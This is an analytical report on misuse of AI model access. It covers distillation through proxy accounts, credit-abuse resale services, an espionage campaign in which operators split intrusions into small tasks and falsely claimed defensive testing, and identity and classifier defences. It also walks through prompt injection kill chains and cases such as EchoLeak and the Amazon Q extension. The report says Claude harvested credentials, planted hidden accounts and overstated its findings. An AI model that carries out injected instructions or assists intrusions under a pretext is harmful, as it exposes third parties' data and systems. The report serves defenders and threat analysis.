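A usage limit on each account might have slowed Alibaba and Zhipu, but it would not have affected Moonshot, whose accounts sent fewer requests than many individual customers do.

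Moonshot's requests in that episode were also unusually varied, because they came from its own customers. People who thought they were using Kimi were getting answers from Claude, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with some of its users. A system that looks for repetitive prompts will have trouble detecting this method, because real people wrote the requests for their own purposes. Forwarding the requests also exposed those people's data to Anthropic, including working credentials for a Russian government database.

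Some labs no longer needed accounts to obtain part of their data. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries such as apps and routing services. MiniMax set up its own resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect such records. A lab that buys conversations skips all four stages because someone else has already gone through them.

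### Google's interruption at the answer

On 12 February 2026, eleven days before Anthropic's first report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Gemini works through a problem step by step before it answers, but normally shows users only a summary of those steps. The attackers apparently wanted to reproduce its reasoning ability in languages other than English.

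Google says that its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. Google interrupted the attack during large-scale use, as happened with MiniMax, but did so by acting on the content of the answers. An attacker can get around a ban by opening a new account, but the model's reasoning is still withheld from that account.

The comparison with Anthropic has limits. The campaign against Google was less than 1% of the size of MiniMax's, and Google does not give the number of accounts, name the attackers or say how many prompts it had answered before it recognised the pattern. It says only that it "lowered the risk" of the attack, so the attackers may have received some useful answers.

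Anthropic now protects Claude's reasoning in a similar way, and attackers have looked for gaps. One lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. The test gave Anthropic a chance to interrupt the attack at the early-use stage, because few honest customers would try thousands of ways to extract the same hidden text.

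### Poison Claude and the free credit

Poison Claude was a resale service that Okta examined in the summer of 2026. Its operators said they used the bonus credits that cloud companies give to new customers, whereas Jet Night ran on stolen company keys. AWS offered new customers $100 in credits, which they could spend on Claude through Bedrock, and another $100 for completing certain activities in the account.

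The operators pooled many such accounts and sent each customer's request through one of them. They charged 5–15% of the official price and accepted cryptocurrency. A configuration mistake exposed the service's own count of 881 customers, 872 of them active.

The operators' advertising is the main evidence for where the access came from. Okta thinks the operators probably got into Bedrock through fraudulent registrations, but it did not trace any request to a particular AWS account. The operators may have bought some accounts from people who specialise in opening them. They could also have used stolen keys and advertised the access as coming from bonus credits because that sounded more respectable.

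If the advertising was accurate, the profit on each account was small. The operators would sell $100 worth of tokens, at the official price, for $5 to $15, so an account that also received the second $100 credit would bring in $10 to $30. The email address, payment card and work of registering have to cost less than that. AWS could therefore make the business unprofitable by adding a few dollars to the cost of opening an account. Banning an account that has already spent its credit would achieve almost nothing.

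The business also needs a constant supply of accounts. If each of the 872 active customers used $50 worth of tokens a month, for example, the operators would need 436 new accounts every month, each with $100 of credit. That many new customers spending all their credit on the same few models should be visible to AWS, though not to Anthropic.

Nobody has said when AWS first had evidence. Before publishing, Okta told Anthropic and Cloudflare what it had found. Cloudflare's network hid the location of the service's server. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the main site but as of 16 July had declined to act against a second address. Okta also told AWS and Google about the apparent abuse of their start-up credits, which a similar service called Ecomagent claimed to use. Google offers start-ups up to $350,000 in credits and Anthropic up to $100,000, so one successful false application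 can be worth as much as thousands of ordinary new accounts.

### The espionage operation of September 2025

In the distillation and resale cases, the provider lost money or a competitive advantage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which the victims were third parties. A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

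The group built a system that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from research to a break-in. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Claude's training should have led it to refuse the operators' requests, but they told it they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences, and each small task looked legitimate by itself. The deception worked long enough for them to start the campaign, but the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection in mid-September 2025.

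Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated and banned accounts as it identified them. That is quick for an investigation but slow compared with the attack. In Anthropic's examples, a break-in takes one to four hours and extracting a database takes two to six, so the two together take three to ten hours. An account that stayed open for all ten days would have had time to do both at least 24 times in succession. Banning the first suspicious account immediately would have stopped it sooner, but might have warned the group before Anthropic found its other accounts.

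By then, the group had broken into a few of the 30 targets. In the intrusions Anthropic describes, Claude collected credentials, copied data and sorted it by its value to intelligence services. It also created hidden accounts so the attackers could return, and the group appears to have passed its access to other teams. The victims had to close the hidden accounts themselves because Anthropic's bans could not, so Anthropic's warnings to them were as important as the bans.

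More break-ins might have succeeded if Claude had been more reliable. It sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. More accurate models would remove this obstacle.

### When each provider first had evidence

The table maps the three cases onto the four stages. Anthropic has published no details of how the espionage group opened or paid for its accounts, so it is impossible to say whether an earlier check would have found them.

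| Stage | Distillation, February 2026 | Poison Claude | Espionage operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account creation | Proxy services opened thousands of accounts under false identities | Operators apparently registered or bought cloud accounts | Unknown |
| Payment | Some accounts shared payment methods | Bonus credits for new customers | Unknown |
| Early use | No separate test reported | No separate test reported | Operators persuaded Claude that the work was defensive |
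| Large-scale use | More than 16 million exchanges | 872 active customers | Attacks on about 30 organisations |
| First reported evidence | During large-scale use, at least for MiniMax | Okta's warning, when the service already had hundreds of customers | During large-scale use |

These are the dates when a provider is known to have recognised the misuse, but some of the evidence existed earlier. For example, DeepSeek's shared payment methods were on record as soon as it paid, but they meant little until Anthropic compared the accounts. Providers have four main ways to act on such evidence sooner.

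### Limits on new accounts

A provider can give new customers a low quota and raise it as they build up a history of normal use. The American agencies advise watching for accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and for subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to their price.

If Anthropic had limited new accounts to 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500 to reach its peak of 3 million exchanges a day. Moonshot's accounts, at six exchanges a day, would never have reached the limit. Attackers can also avoid such a limit by opening accounts months in advance, so that the accounts no longer count as new when they are used.

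Low quotas on new accounts delay honest customers. A start-up launching a product may need thousands of requests on its first day, and a low quota would send it to a competitor. The provider can offer a higher quota to customers who prove who they are, but an attacker who gets past the identity check would receive it too.

Since Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic has also stopped new API accounts from changing the earlier parts of a conversation that led to Claude's reasoning, because attackers often do this to make Claude reveal that reasoning. Honest developers sometimes edit earlier messages too, for example to shorten a long conversation, and those with new accounts have to find another way.

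### Linking related accounts

Account linking means looking for signs that one organisation controls many accounts, such as a shared payment card, network address or schedule. Banning accounts individually leaves the operator with thousands of others, so Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together.

In one misuse case in Anthropic's September report, login records linked an unremarkable-looking account to a banned group of fraudulent accounts. Someone had used Claude through the account to draft a complete grant application, in about an hour, for research on viruses related to smallpox. The account's logins came through proxies that the banned group had also used, and it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic could tell from the login records that something was wrong with the account without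 having to judge whether the research was dangerous.

Links between accounts can also be misleading, because colleagues may pay with the same company card and thousands of students may share a university's network address. Residential proxies make this worse, since the suspicious address may belong to a household uninvolved in the attack. Okta warns that blocking such addresses is risky for this reason.

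Location is also a weak signal. Okta reports that Anthropic built a system to detect abuse in Asian time zones, aiming to track proxy services for the Chinese market, and later said it would remove the system. Singapore, where Anthropic's service is available, shares a time zone with Beijing. Treating Singapore and Japan as safe would also have been a mistake, because most of the accounts in Moonshot's network appeared to be there.

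Attackers adapt by giving each account its own card, email address and connection, as Alibaba did with its first pool. They can also spread their requests over several companies. The American agencies therefore recommend that model developers, cloud companies and resellers compare their observations. Sharing more information could reveal networks that no single company can recognise, but it would also give more companies access to customers' data and could pass one company's mistaken suspicion on to all the others.

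### Identity checks

Anthropic began asking some users to verify their identity in April 2026. According to its help page, individuals must provide a physical government photo ID and may also need to take a live selfie, while organisations must give details such as their legal name. The company Persona runs the checks. TechRadar reports that the process usually takes less than five minutes and that documents from most countries are accepted.

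Anthropic can require an identity check when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers, but many of the customers checked will still be honest. Suppose 1% of a million new accounts are fraudulent, and a detection system flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 2% of the honest ones. It will flag 9,000 fraudulent accounts and 19,800 honest ones. If the provider banned them all, more than two-thirds of the bans would be mistakes. If it asks for identification instead, most of the honest users can stay, but if 5% of the flagged honest users have no suitable document or refuse to show one, 990 of them will lose their accounts.

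Users who verify their identity give up some privacy. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* notes that Persona collects measurements of the user's face, which count as biometric data. Anthropic says that it uses the data only to confirm who people are, but a breach could still expose it, and users can't change their faces as they would a leaked password. Journalists and dissidents may have good reasons to avoid leaving such a record, even if they use Claude only for permitted purposes.

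An identity check is most effective against a business that needs hundreds of cheap accounts. A reseller who earns $15 from each account cannot pay many people to show their passports. The check is less effective against a state intelligence service, which may need only a few accounts and can recruit people with genuine documents.

The check also has to apply at the provider where the account is opened. Persona's check on Anthropic's customers does not cover accounts opened at AWS, so it would not have stopped Poison Claude's supply from Bedrock.

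Okta instead recommends that services require a passkey, a login credential tied to a device, at sign-up. It has not seen anyone use passkeys in a fraudulent sign-up campaign, though this may be because few services require them. Okta also sells software that supports passkeys. But a passkey does not reveal the customer's name or face, so requiring one intrudes much less on honest users' privacy than requiring a passport.

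Okta recorded more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts, which it calls brute-force, at an AI video company with a free trial. They came from only 251 network addresses. The blog post dates them from June 2023 to July 2026, whereas Kirk describes a single month in 2026. The shorter period would mean about 3,500 attempts a day and the longer one fewer than 100. Either way, the attempts averaged more than 400 per address, so a simple limit on sign-ups per address would have stopped them until the attackers found more addresses.

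### Behaviour classifiers

A classifier is a program that sorts requests into categories, such as normal use and likely distillation. It can examine the text, the account's behaviour over time, or both. Automated safeguards of this kind and human investigators found the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

Classifiers that examine one exchange at a time fail to detect misuse spread over many. The espionage group exploited this gap by dividing its attacks into small tasks. An app studio in China also exploited this gap when it used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, where they talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Claude's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation showed that the studio was charging users who thought they were talking to real people.

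Looking at behaviour over a longer period solves part of this problem, but the provider must keep records of its customers' activity. Some business customers, including some on Azure, can arrange for the provider not to store their prompts. One platform in Anthropic's September report used such an arrangement to hide requests made by virus researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Ending these arrangements would expose more misuse, but would also exclude hospitals or law firms that cannot let an outside company keep their data.

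Honest customers can also behave like distillers. A company that uses Claude to grade 50,000 exam answers will send nearly identical prompts at high speed. A security company testing a client's network may send several requests a second, as the espionage group did. The provider can ask such customers to explain their work before banning them, but this gives a real attacker more time.

The American agencies suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to a suspected distiller, instead of blocking it, so that the answers are less useful for training. Google already uses defences that can reduce the performance of models trained on Gemini's outputs. The attacker may waste weeks on poor data before noticing. But a customer suspected by mistake also gets worse answers, and has less chance to complain than someone whose account has been closed. The agencies say that Chinese companies already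 test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures, so attackers may notice the change before honest users do.

Misuse in biology is even harder to identify, because seeing every request may not reveal whether the work is dangerous. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic found that such a request would normally have gone through the platform that hid its prompts. It banned the associated accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. The operator also changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models.

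Researchers developing vaccines may ask many of the same questions as people developing weapons. Anthropic concluded that it can offer its most advanced biology capabilities safely only to users it has approved in advance. Advance approval moves the decision to the first stage, before anyone sends a request. It would exclude competent scientists whose institutions are unknown to Anthropic or are in countries it does not serve. An approved user could also still share access, as the contractor did with Claude Mythos Preview.

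## Prompt injection: attacks that use an application's own access to a model

A prompt injection attack uses the access that somebody else's application already has to a model, so the attacker does not need an account or a stolen key. The attacker places instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, and the model may carry them out with the application's permissions. Those permissions can include reading files, sending messages and running commands.

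The application sends its requests with a valid key from its usual address, so the provider sees an ordinary customer. Revoking the key would only break the application, and a few extra requests cost too little to set off a spending alert. The harm depends on which data and tools the model can reach, so the people who build and run the application have most of the chances to prevent it.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

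A language model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens, including the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents the application has fetched. Nothing in the model's design reliably marks which parts the model should treat as instructions. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay about their research paper of the same name, write that a model processes an instruction hidden in a document "with the same authority as a system command".

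Databases have a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form meant for data. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data. For this reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has called it a "serious mistake" to treat prompt injection and SQL injection as alike, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, 2026).

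In a direct injection, the attacker types malicious instructions into the application. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts them in a web page, email or document that another person's application will retrieve. Indirect injection is more dangerous because one such page can affect everyone whose application reads it.

Developers train models to resist such instructions and add filters that look for them, but these measures only make each attack less likely to succeed, and an attacker can keep trying. In November 2024, someone took about $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by an AI agent called Freysa, on the 482nd attempt to persuade it to release the money.

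A stricter design gives the user's request to one model and the untrusted content to another. Nassi and colleagues classify this as prevention but rate its effect on usability as high. If an email cannot influence what an assistant does, the assistant may be unable to act on a colleague's legitimate request to move a meeting. The first stage is therefore hardest to block in assistants that read text from strangers and act on it, which are the ones people find most useful.

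### The seven stages of promptware

Nassi and colleagues use the word "promptware" for input that makes an application's model do something malicious with the application's permissions. The first version of their paper, from January 2026, listed five attack stages. The revised version of 10 February, by Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), lists seven. The table shows how many of the paper's 36 example cases include each stage, counted from the paper's list.

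| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The model reads the attacker's text | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text overcomes the model's training or the application's safeguards | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model looks for files, tools and services it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text stays where the model will read it again | 17 |
| Command and control | The model fetches new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
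| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other applications, users or devices | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The model steals data, moves money, runs code or does other harm | 36 |

Lockheed Martin's original chain begins with reconnaissance because a human attacker studies the victim before sending anything. Promptware can do this research after it has entered the application. An attacker who hides instructions in a website may not know which applications will visit it, so they can instruct the model to find out what it has access to and choose the next step accordingly. If the attacker is targeting a known application, they can study it beforehand and skip this stage, which probably explains why only one case includes it.

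Persistence takes two forms. Malicious text in an email or shared document becomes active again only when the application retrieves it. Text in an assistant's long-term memory is more dangerous, because the application adds it to every later conversation. Command and control requires persistence and an application that fetches material from the internet. In an October 2024 demonstration, a researcher planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it check a GitHub page for new instructions.

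Only the first and last stages occur in every case, so an attacker can skip most of the others. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), which breaks the malicious text into components, treats the promptware stages as optional and says they need not run in order. Interrupting persistence, for example, does not stop an attacker who can steal the data on the first attempt.

### How many attacks crossed four stages

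The 36 cases date from February 2023 to January 2026 and are a mix of real incidents and researchers' demonstrations. The paper doesn't explain how the cases were chosen, how an attack was judged to have reached a stage, or whether more than one person checked each decision.

The paper also gives inconsistent totals for the cases that crossed four or more stages. The total is at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction and 22 in the table of results, which matches a count of the individual cases. The introduction's figure may cover only 2025 and 2026, when 15 cases reached four stages.

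| Period | Cases | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 13 | 9 |

No case reached six stages. Nassi and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown steadily more complex, which is plausible because applications have gained memory and tools that attackers can use. But the choice of cases could also produce this trend. One researcher, Johann Rehberger, was responsible for 12 of the 36 cases, and Nassi helped write three others, all of which reached five stages. Researchers have good reason to demonstrate longer chains than anyone has shown before, while thieves have no reason to use more stages than they need to get the data.

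The total also depends on a generous definition of persistence. In nine cases, the paper counts persistence because the malicious text remained in an email, document or similar item that the application might retrieve again. If that did not count, five of the nine would have fewer than four stages and the total would drop from 22 to 17.

### Whether jailbreaking is privilege escalation

A more basic objection to the paper's second stage is that jailbreaking differs from privilege escalation in ordinary computing, which gives an intruder new permissions, such as those of an administrator. Jailbreaking gets a model to do what its training taught it to refuse, but it gives the application no new permissions. If an email assistant cannot delete files, jailbreaking its model will not let it delete them.

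Nassi and colleagues acknowledge the difference and use "privilege" to mean the model's willingness to use abilities it already has. They present the stages as an aid to structured thinking, not a rigid classification, and note that an attacker can skip this stage if the model would follow the injected instructions anyway.

That is a reasonable defence of the chain as a planning tool. It fits less well with counting stages to show that attacks have become more complex, because a count needs fixed definitions. Some entries in the privilege escalation column are not jailbreaks. For EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the label refers to the application automatically mixing outside text with internal data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection techniques, classifies that label as a way of delivering the text.

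The distinction also matters for choosing defences. Safety training can make the model less willing to misuse a tool, but only a limit enforced by other software can remove the model's access to it. Someone who takes the name literally might wrongly expect training to control what an attacker can reach.

### NVIDIA's five stages

The chip company NVIDIA published its own chain in September 2025, four months before the promptware paper. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* has no stage for privilege escalation. Its five stages are:

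- **Recon:** the attacker studies the application, often by probing it and watching for errors.
- **Poison:** the attacker puts malicious text where the model will eventually read it.
- **Hijack:** the model reads the text and begins to follow it.
- **Persist:** the text survives in the conversation, memory or a shared database.
- **Impact:** the model's output causes something to happen outside the model, such as a payment.

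For agents that make their own plans, NVIDIA adds a loop called iterate/pivot, in which the attacker changes the agent's goals, spreads to other data or sends new commands. This loop roughly covers the lateral movement and command-and-control stages of the promptware chain.

NVIDIA's chain is more useful for finding places to stop an attack around the moment of entry, because it separates poisoning from hijacking. In its worked example, an attacker hides instructions in a post on a developer forum, and a company's application copies the post into a database. The attack does nothing until another user asks a related question and the model reads the post. The company could remove the hidden characters before storing the post. It could also process forum posts and internal documents in separate requests, so that a hijacked model would have no internal documents to expose.

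The promptware chain describes in more detail what happens after entry, especially how an attack spreads and receives new instructions. NVIDIA recommends disrupting reconnaissance early by restricting access to the application and removing details from error messages. That can work against an outsider probing a private application, but it does less against promptware already inside, which can use the model to get the same information. Nassi and colleagues list no defence against their version of this stage.

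### The tampered Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, an attacker added instructions to a program that Amazon then distributed to its own customers. Amazon Q Developer is an AI assistant for programmers, and the program was its extension for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. MITRE records the incident in ATLAS as AML.CS0047 and describes seven steps:

1. The attacker wrote a prompt telling an AI agent to delete a user's files and cloud resources.
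2. They obtained a GitHub token from the settings of the system that built the extension. The token had broader permissions than it should have had.
3. On 13 July, they used it to add malicious code to the extension. The release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0, which came out on 17 July.
4. Users installed the new version.
5. The malicious code was supposed to launch the Q agent with all its tools approved in advance and no questions to the user.
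6. The agent was supposed to receive the attacker's prompt.
7. It was then supposed to delete the files and cloud resources.

MITRE's summary of the case accepts Amazon's finding that the attack failed, although MITRE's last step reads as though the deletion happened. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says the malicious code reached customers but that a syntax error, a mistake in how the attacker wrote it, prevented it from changing anything. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's record of the flaw, specifies that the code ran when the extension started but that the error stopped it from calling the agent. The attack therefore failed at the fifth step.

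On 23 July, AWS said that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that no users were affected. On 25 July, it revised the statement to acknowledge that the code had gone out in a release. An AWS spokesperson also said that no customer resources were affected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant*. Because the extension's code was public, outsiders could check Amazon's explanation about the syntax error themselves.

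404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer Wiping Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the attacker claimed to have got in with a simple proposed change to the code. The attacker also said they could have done much more damage. McLaughlin, a journalist at The Information, writes that the attacker wanted to see whether Amazon would admit to the problem, and that Amazon failed this test.

Defences could have stopped the attack at several points before the attacker's own mistake did. A read-only token would have prevented the third step. A reviewer checking changes before each release would have had four days to notice this one. Amazon acknowledged the problem on 23 July, six days after the release, and by then working code could have deleted many customers' files. Amazon revoked the token, withdrew version 1.84.0 and told users to install 1.85.0.

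MITRE classifies the sixth step as a direct prompt injection, but the attacker's code would have launched the agent and prompted it as a legitimate program does, so the attacker didn't need to hide instructions in data. The case resembles that of the malicious LiteLLM packages in this respect, but here the attacker wanted to use the victims' agents rather than steal their keys.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

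EchoLeak is a clearer example of hiding instructions in data. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a worker's emails, documents and messages. Aim Security found that a single email from outside the organisation could make Copilot send some of that information to an attacker.

The victim didn't have to open the email or click anything. When they later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with other material that seemed relevant. The hidden instructions then made Copilot find sensitive information and put it in an image's web address. The victim's program would try to load the image automatically, sending the information out.

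*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes three defences that the attack got past:

| Defence | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A filter for prompt injections | It did not recognise the email as malicious |
| Removal of outside links from Copilot's answers | It missed links written in a less common format |
| A list of addresses from which the program could load content | A Microsoft Teams address on the list would fetch content from other servers |

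An attacker could test an email against their own Copilot account until it got past all three defences, then send it to other organisations that used the same ones. The three together therefore offered less protection than they would have against an attacker who could not test emails beforehand. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports that Aim found several versions of the attack.

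Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw became public on 11 June. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker had used it to reach customers' data. MITRE also records no evidence of real attacks and classifies the case as an exercise. Most of this evidence comes from Microsoft, but the company was well placed to look because any stolen data would have passed through its Teams service.

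Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, calls EchoLeak the first known attack on an AI agent that required no click. The underlying method was older, as Willison (2025) had already seen similar data thefts in a dozen products. He calls the combination that makes them possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, so a developer can remove whichever one users will miss least.

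### Interruptions after entry

Schneier and colleagues advise defenders to assume that malicious text will get in and to break the chain later. The best place to break it depends on what the attacker wants. The table compares four later ways to break the chain in the two cases, assuming the Amazon Q code had worked.

| Interruption | Amazon Q extension | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on tools | Prevents the damage if the agent cannot delete files or cloud resources | Helps only if Copilot keeps outside emails apart from internal data |
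| Human approval | Fails, because the attacker's code turns it off | Works if Copilot asks before contacting an outside address |
| Protected memory | No effect | No effect, because the text is in the mailbox |
| Blocked outbound connections | Does not protect files on the user's computer | Prevents the theft if no permitted service will pass the data on |

Nassi and colleagues rate 21 kinds of defence, using their own judgement rather than experiments, and conclude that strong prevention generally makes an application less useful. They also find much less work on the later stages of an attack than on entry and jailbreaking, with only three kinds of defence for command and control and three for lateral movement.

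**Limits on tools.** The safest limit is to leave out any tool the application does not need. If a coding assistant only explains code, its developer can leave out tools that delete files. An assistant that must sometimes delete files can work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do not affect the user's real files. The user then has to move the finished work out of the sandbox, which takes time.

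Some developers restrict the tools a model can use while it is processing untrusted text, but this can fail if the restriction ends too soon. In an August 2025 demonstration against Google Assistant, researchers got around this kind of restriction by putting instructions in a calendar invitation that took effect only when the user later wrote something harmless, such as "thank you". The assistant then opened Zoom and streamed video of the user. To prevent this, the restriction would have had to last for as long as the invitation remained in the conversation.

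**Human approval** before a risky action works only if the request comes in time and the user understands it. In a January 2026 demonstration against the note-taking application Notion, the software saved the AI's changes before the user approved them, and data could leak at that point. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that some commands in its coding assistants could run without confirmation, and that invisible characters could disguise them.

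In another ATLAS case, AML.CS0049, a researcher published a poisoned add-on for the assistant Clawdbot. Clawdbot asked users for permission before running the add-on's command, but the command contacted a web address that resembled the add-on site's real one. Sixteen people downloaded and ran the add-on in its first eight hours. The case shows that user approval can fail, but MITRE doesn't report how many people refused, so the failure rate is unknown.

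Asking for approval less often may help, because people who see dozens of routine requests a day are likely to stop reading them. NVIDIA recommends identifying actions that change something or expose data, and requiring approval or an automatic check for them. The setting that turns approval off also needs protection. In the Amazon Q case, the program that launched the agent could turn approval off. A malicious web page could do the same in a later demonstration against OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot. An employer could prevent this by locking the setting centrally, so that neither the program nor the user can change it.

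Asking once for broad permission is weaker still. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in Amazon Q's extensions that let a malicious project run commands automatically after a user agreed to trust it. The user had approved opening the project but probably didn't know this would also run its commands.

**Protected memory.** An application can ask users before saving anything to long-term memory, and let them see and delete what is there. This is most useful against attacks used to monitor someone over weeks or to deliver new commands later. Six of the 36 cases planted text in memory or a similar place that the application always reads. Blocking that step would also have prevented the ChatGPT attack from receiving commands through GitHub.

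Protecting memory does not undo what an attack has already done. In a February 2026 demonstration, researchers used a web page to make OpenClaw run a malicious script, which planted instructions for later sessions. Blocking those instructions would have stopped the researchers from sending further commands, but the script would already have run. Clearing the memory regularly has the same limitation and also deletes things the user wanted the assistant to remember.

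**Blocked outbound connections.** Limiting connections to a list of permitted addresses fails if an attacker can receive data through any of them. EchoLeak got past such a list because a permitted Microsoft service would contact other servers. In ForcedLeak, an attack on AI agents from the business software company Salesforce, researchers found that a permitted web domain had expired and bought it for $5. Data sent to that domain would then have reached them without being blocked. Developers need to check who owns each permitted address and whether the service there can forward data elsewhere.

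An application that only summarises documents may not need to contact outside addresses, and blocking them would cause its users little inconvenience. A coding assistant is harder to restrict because it has to download software and read documentation. It could still download software in a separate environment that holds no private data.

These measures can lose much of their value if the attacker can run ordinary code on the computer. In demonstrations against Anthropic's computer-use agent and the coding agent Devin, injected text made the agent install conventional remote-control software. The researcher could then control the machine without going through the model, so limits on the model's tools and memory no longer applied. As in an ordinary break-in, a firewall on the company's network could still block the connection, and security software could detect the program.

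## Attackers who run open-weight models on stolen computers

An attacker who breaks into a company's cloud account can start machines there, download an open-weight model and run it without sending a request to any AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore can't detect this use by examining requests, or stop it by revoking a key or banning an account.

The attacker can also modify and fine-tune an open-weight model, as *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains. Further training can stop the model from refusing harmful requests. The espionage group that used Claude Code in 2025 had to present its work as defensive to get Claude to comply, but an attacker with a modified open-weight model can skip that step.

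### UNC6508 and the models in breached clouds

On 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that hackers had installed open-weight models inside cloud environments they had broken into. It suspects UNC6508, a group it links to China and has traced back to 2023. UNC6508 spies on academic, medical and military research organisations in North America, and has also tried to obtain their unpublished AI research.

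Google observed the models being deployed but only suspected that UNC6508 was responsible, according to SiliconANGLE. It attributed the group's earlier espionage to UNC6508 with "high confidence", however, because of overlapping infrastructure and the choice of targets, according to *UNC6508*, an entry in Malpedia, a reference work on malicious software. Some news reports stated as fact that UNC6508 ran the models. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington denied the report's allegations and said that China opposes hacking.

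News reports also differ on whose computers the group used. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off* says the models ran in the cloud environments of the group's targets. World Journal's *谷歌：中國把AI放在竊取網路上運作以躲避偵測*, which draws on an NBC report, says the clouds were unconnected to the organisations the group was spying on. If World Journal is right, a hospital whose research was stolen could search its own systems thoroughly and find no trace of the model. The cloud account's owner might find the model but not know what it was for.

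Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told NBC that the hackers use other people's systems to avoid commercial services that might monitor them, and to get around those services' safeguards. Google's inference about their motives is plausible, but free computing power would be a sufficient reason by itself.

### The GitHub token and the graphics processors

Google's report also covers an intrusion from April 2026 in which the attacker pursued hosted models and computing power together. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, gives the steps:

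1. The attacker entered a company's cloud environment with a GitHub token that had been left exposed.
2. They switched on AI services and installed software for reaching models.
3. They started machines, and asked for a higher quota of graphics processors, the chips that run large models.

This may be the Mandiant case in which an intruder used an exposed GitHub token to create a service account with permission to edit a company's resources. Google has not linked this attacker to UNC6508.

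A provider could have interrupted the second step by refusing requests to its hosted models, but the attacker would still have had the machines. Mitchell says the machines were for "unauthorised AI workloads" but does not name a model. It was most likely an open-weight model, since outsiders cannot normally download any other kind.

Stolen machines can run up a victim's bill more slowly than stolen keys. According to Help Net Security, Google contrasts cryptojacking, which drains a victim's resources slowly, with LLMjacking, which can cause huge charges within hours. Google counts the theft of graphics processors as LLMjacking, but its costs can look more like those of cryptojacking, because the cloud company charges by the hour however many questions the model answers. At a hypothetical $50 an hour, a machine with eight graphics processors would add $1,200 a day to the victim's bill, and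 the attacker would need 2,500 such machines to match the $125,000 an hour of the Jet Night case. A spending alert set high enough to ignore ordinary busy days could miss a single machine for months.

### Five stages that remain visible

The attacker still leaves traces, but almost all of them are in the records of the cloud account's owner and the cloud company.

| Stage | Who can see it | Possible interruption |
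|---|---|---|
| Cloud entry | The owner, in login records, and the cloud company | Revoke exposed credentials, or use ones that soon expire |
| Quota request | The owner's administrator, and the cloud company, which decides on it | Confirm the request with a person the owner has named in advance |
| Machine creation | The owner, in the activity log, and the cloud company | Forbid graphics-processor machines in accounts that don't need them |
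| Model download | The owner, if it records network traffic, and the site that supplies the model | Allow downloads only from approved addresses |
| Sustained computing load | The owner, in usage figures and the bill, and the cloud company | Shut down machines that nobody can explain |

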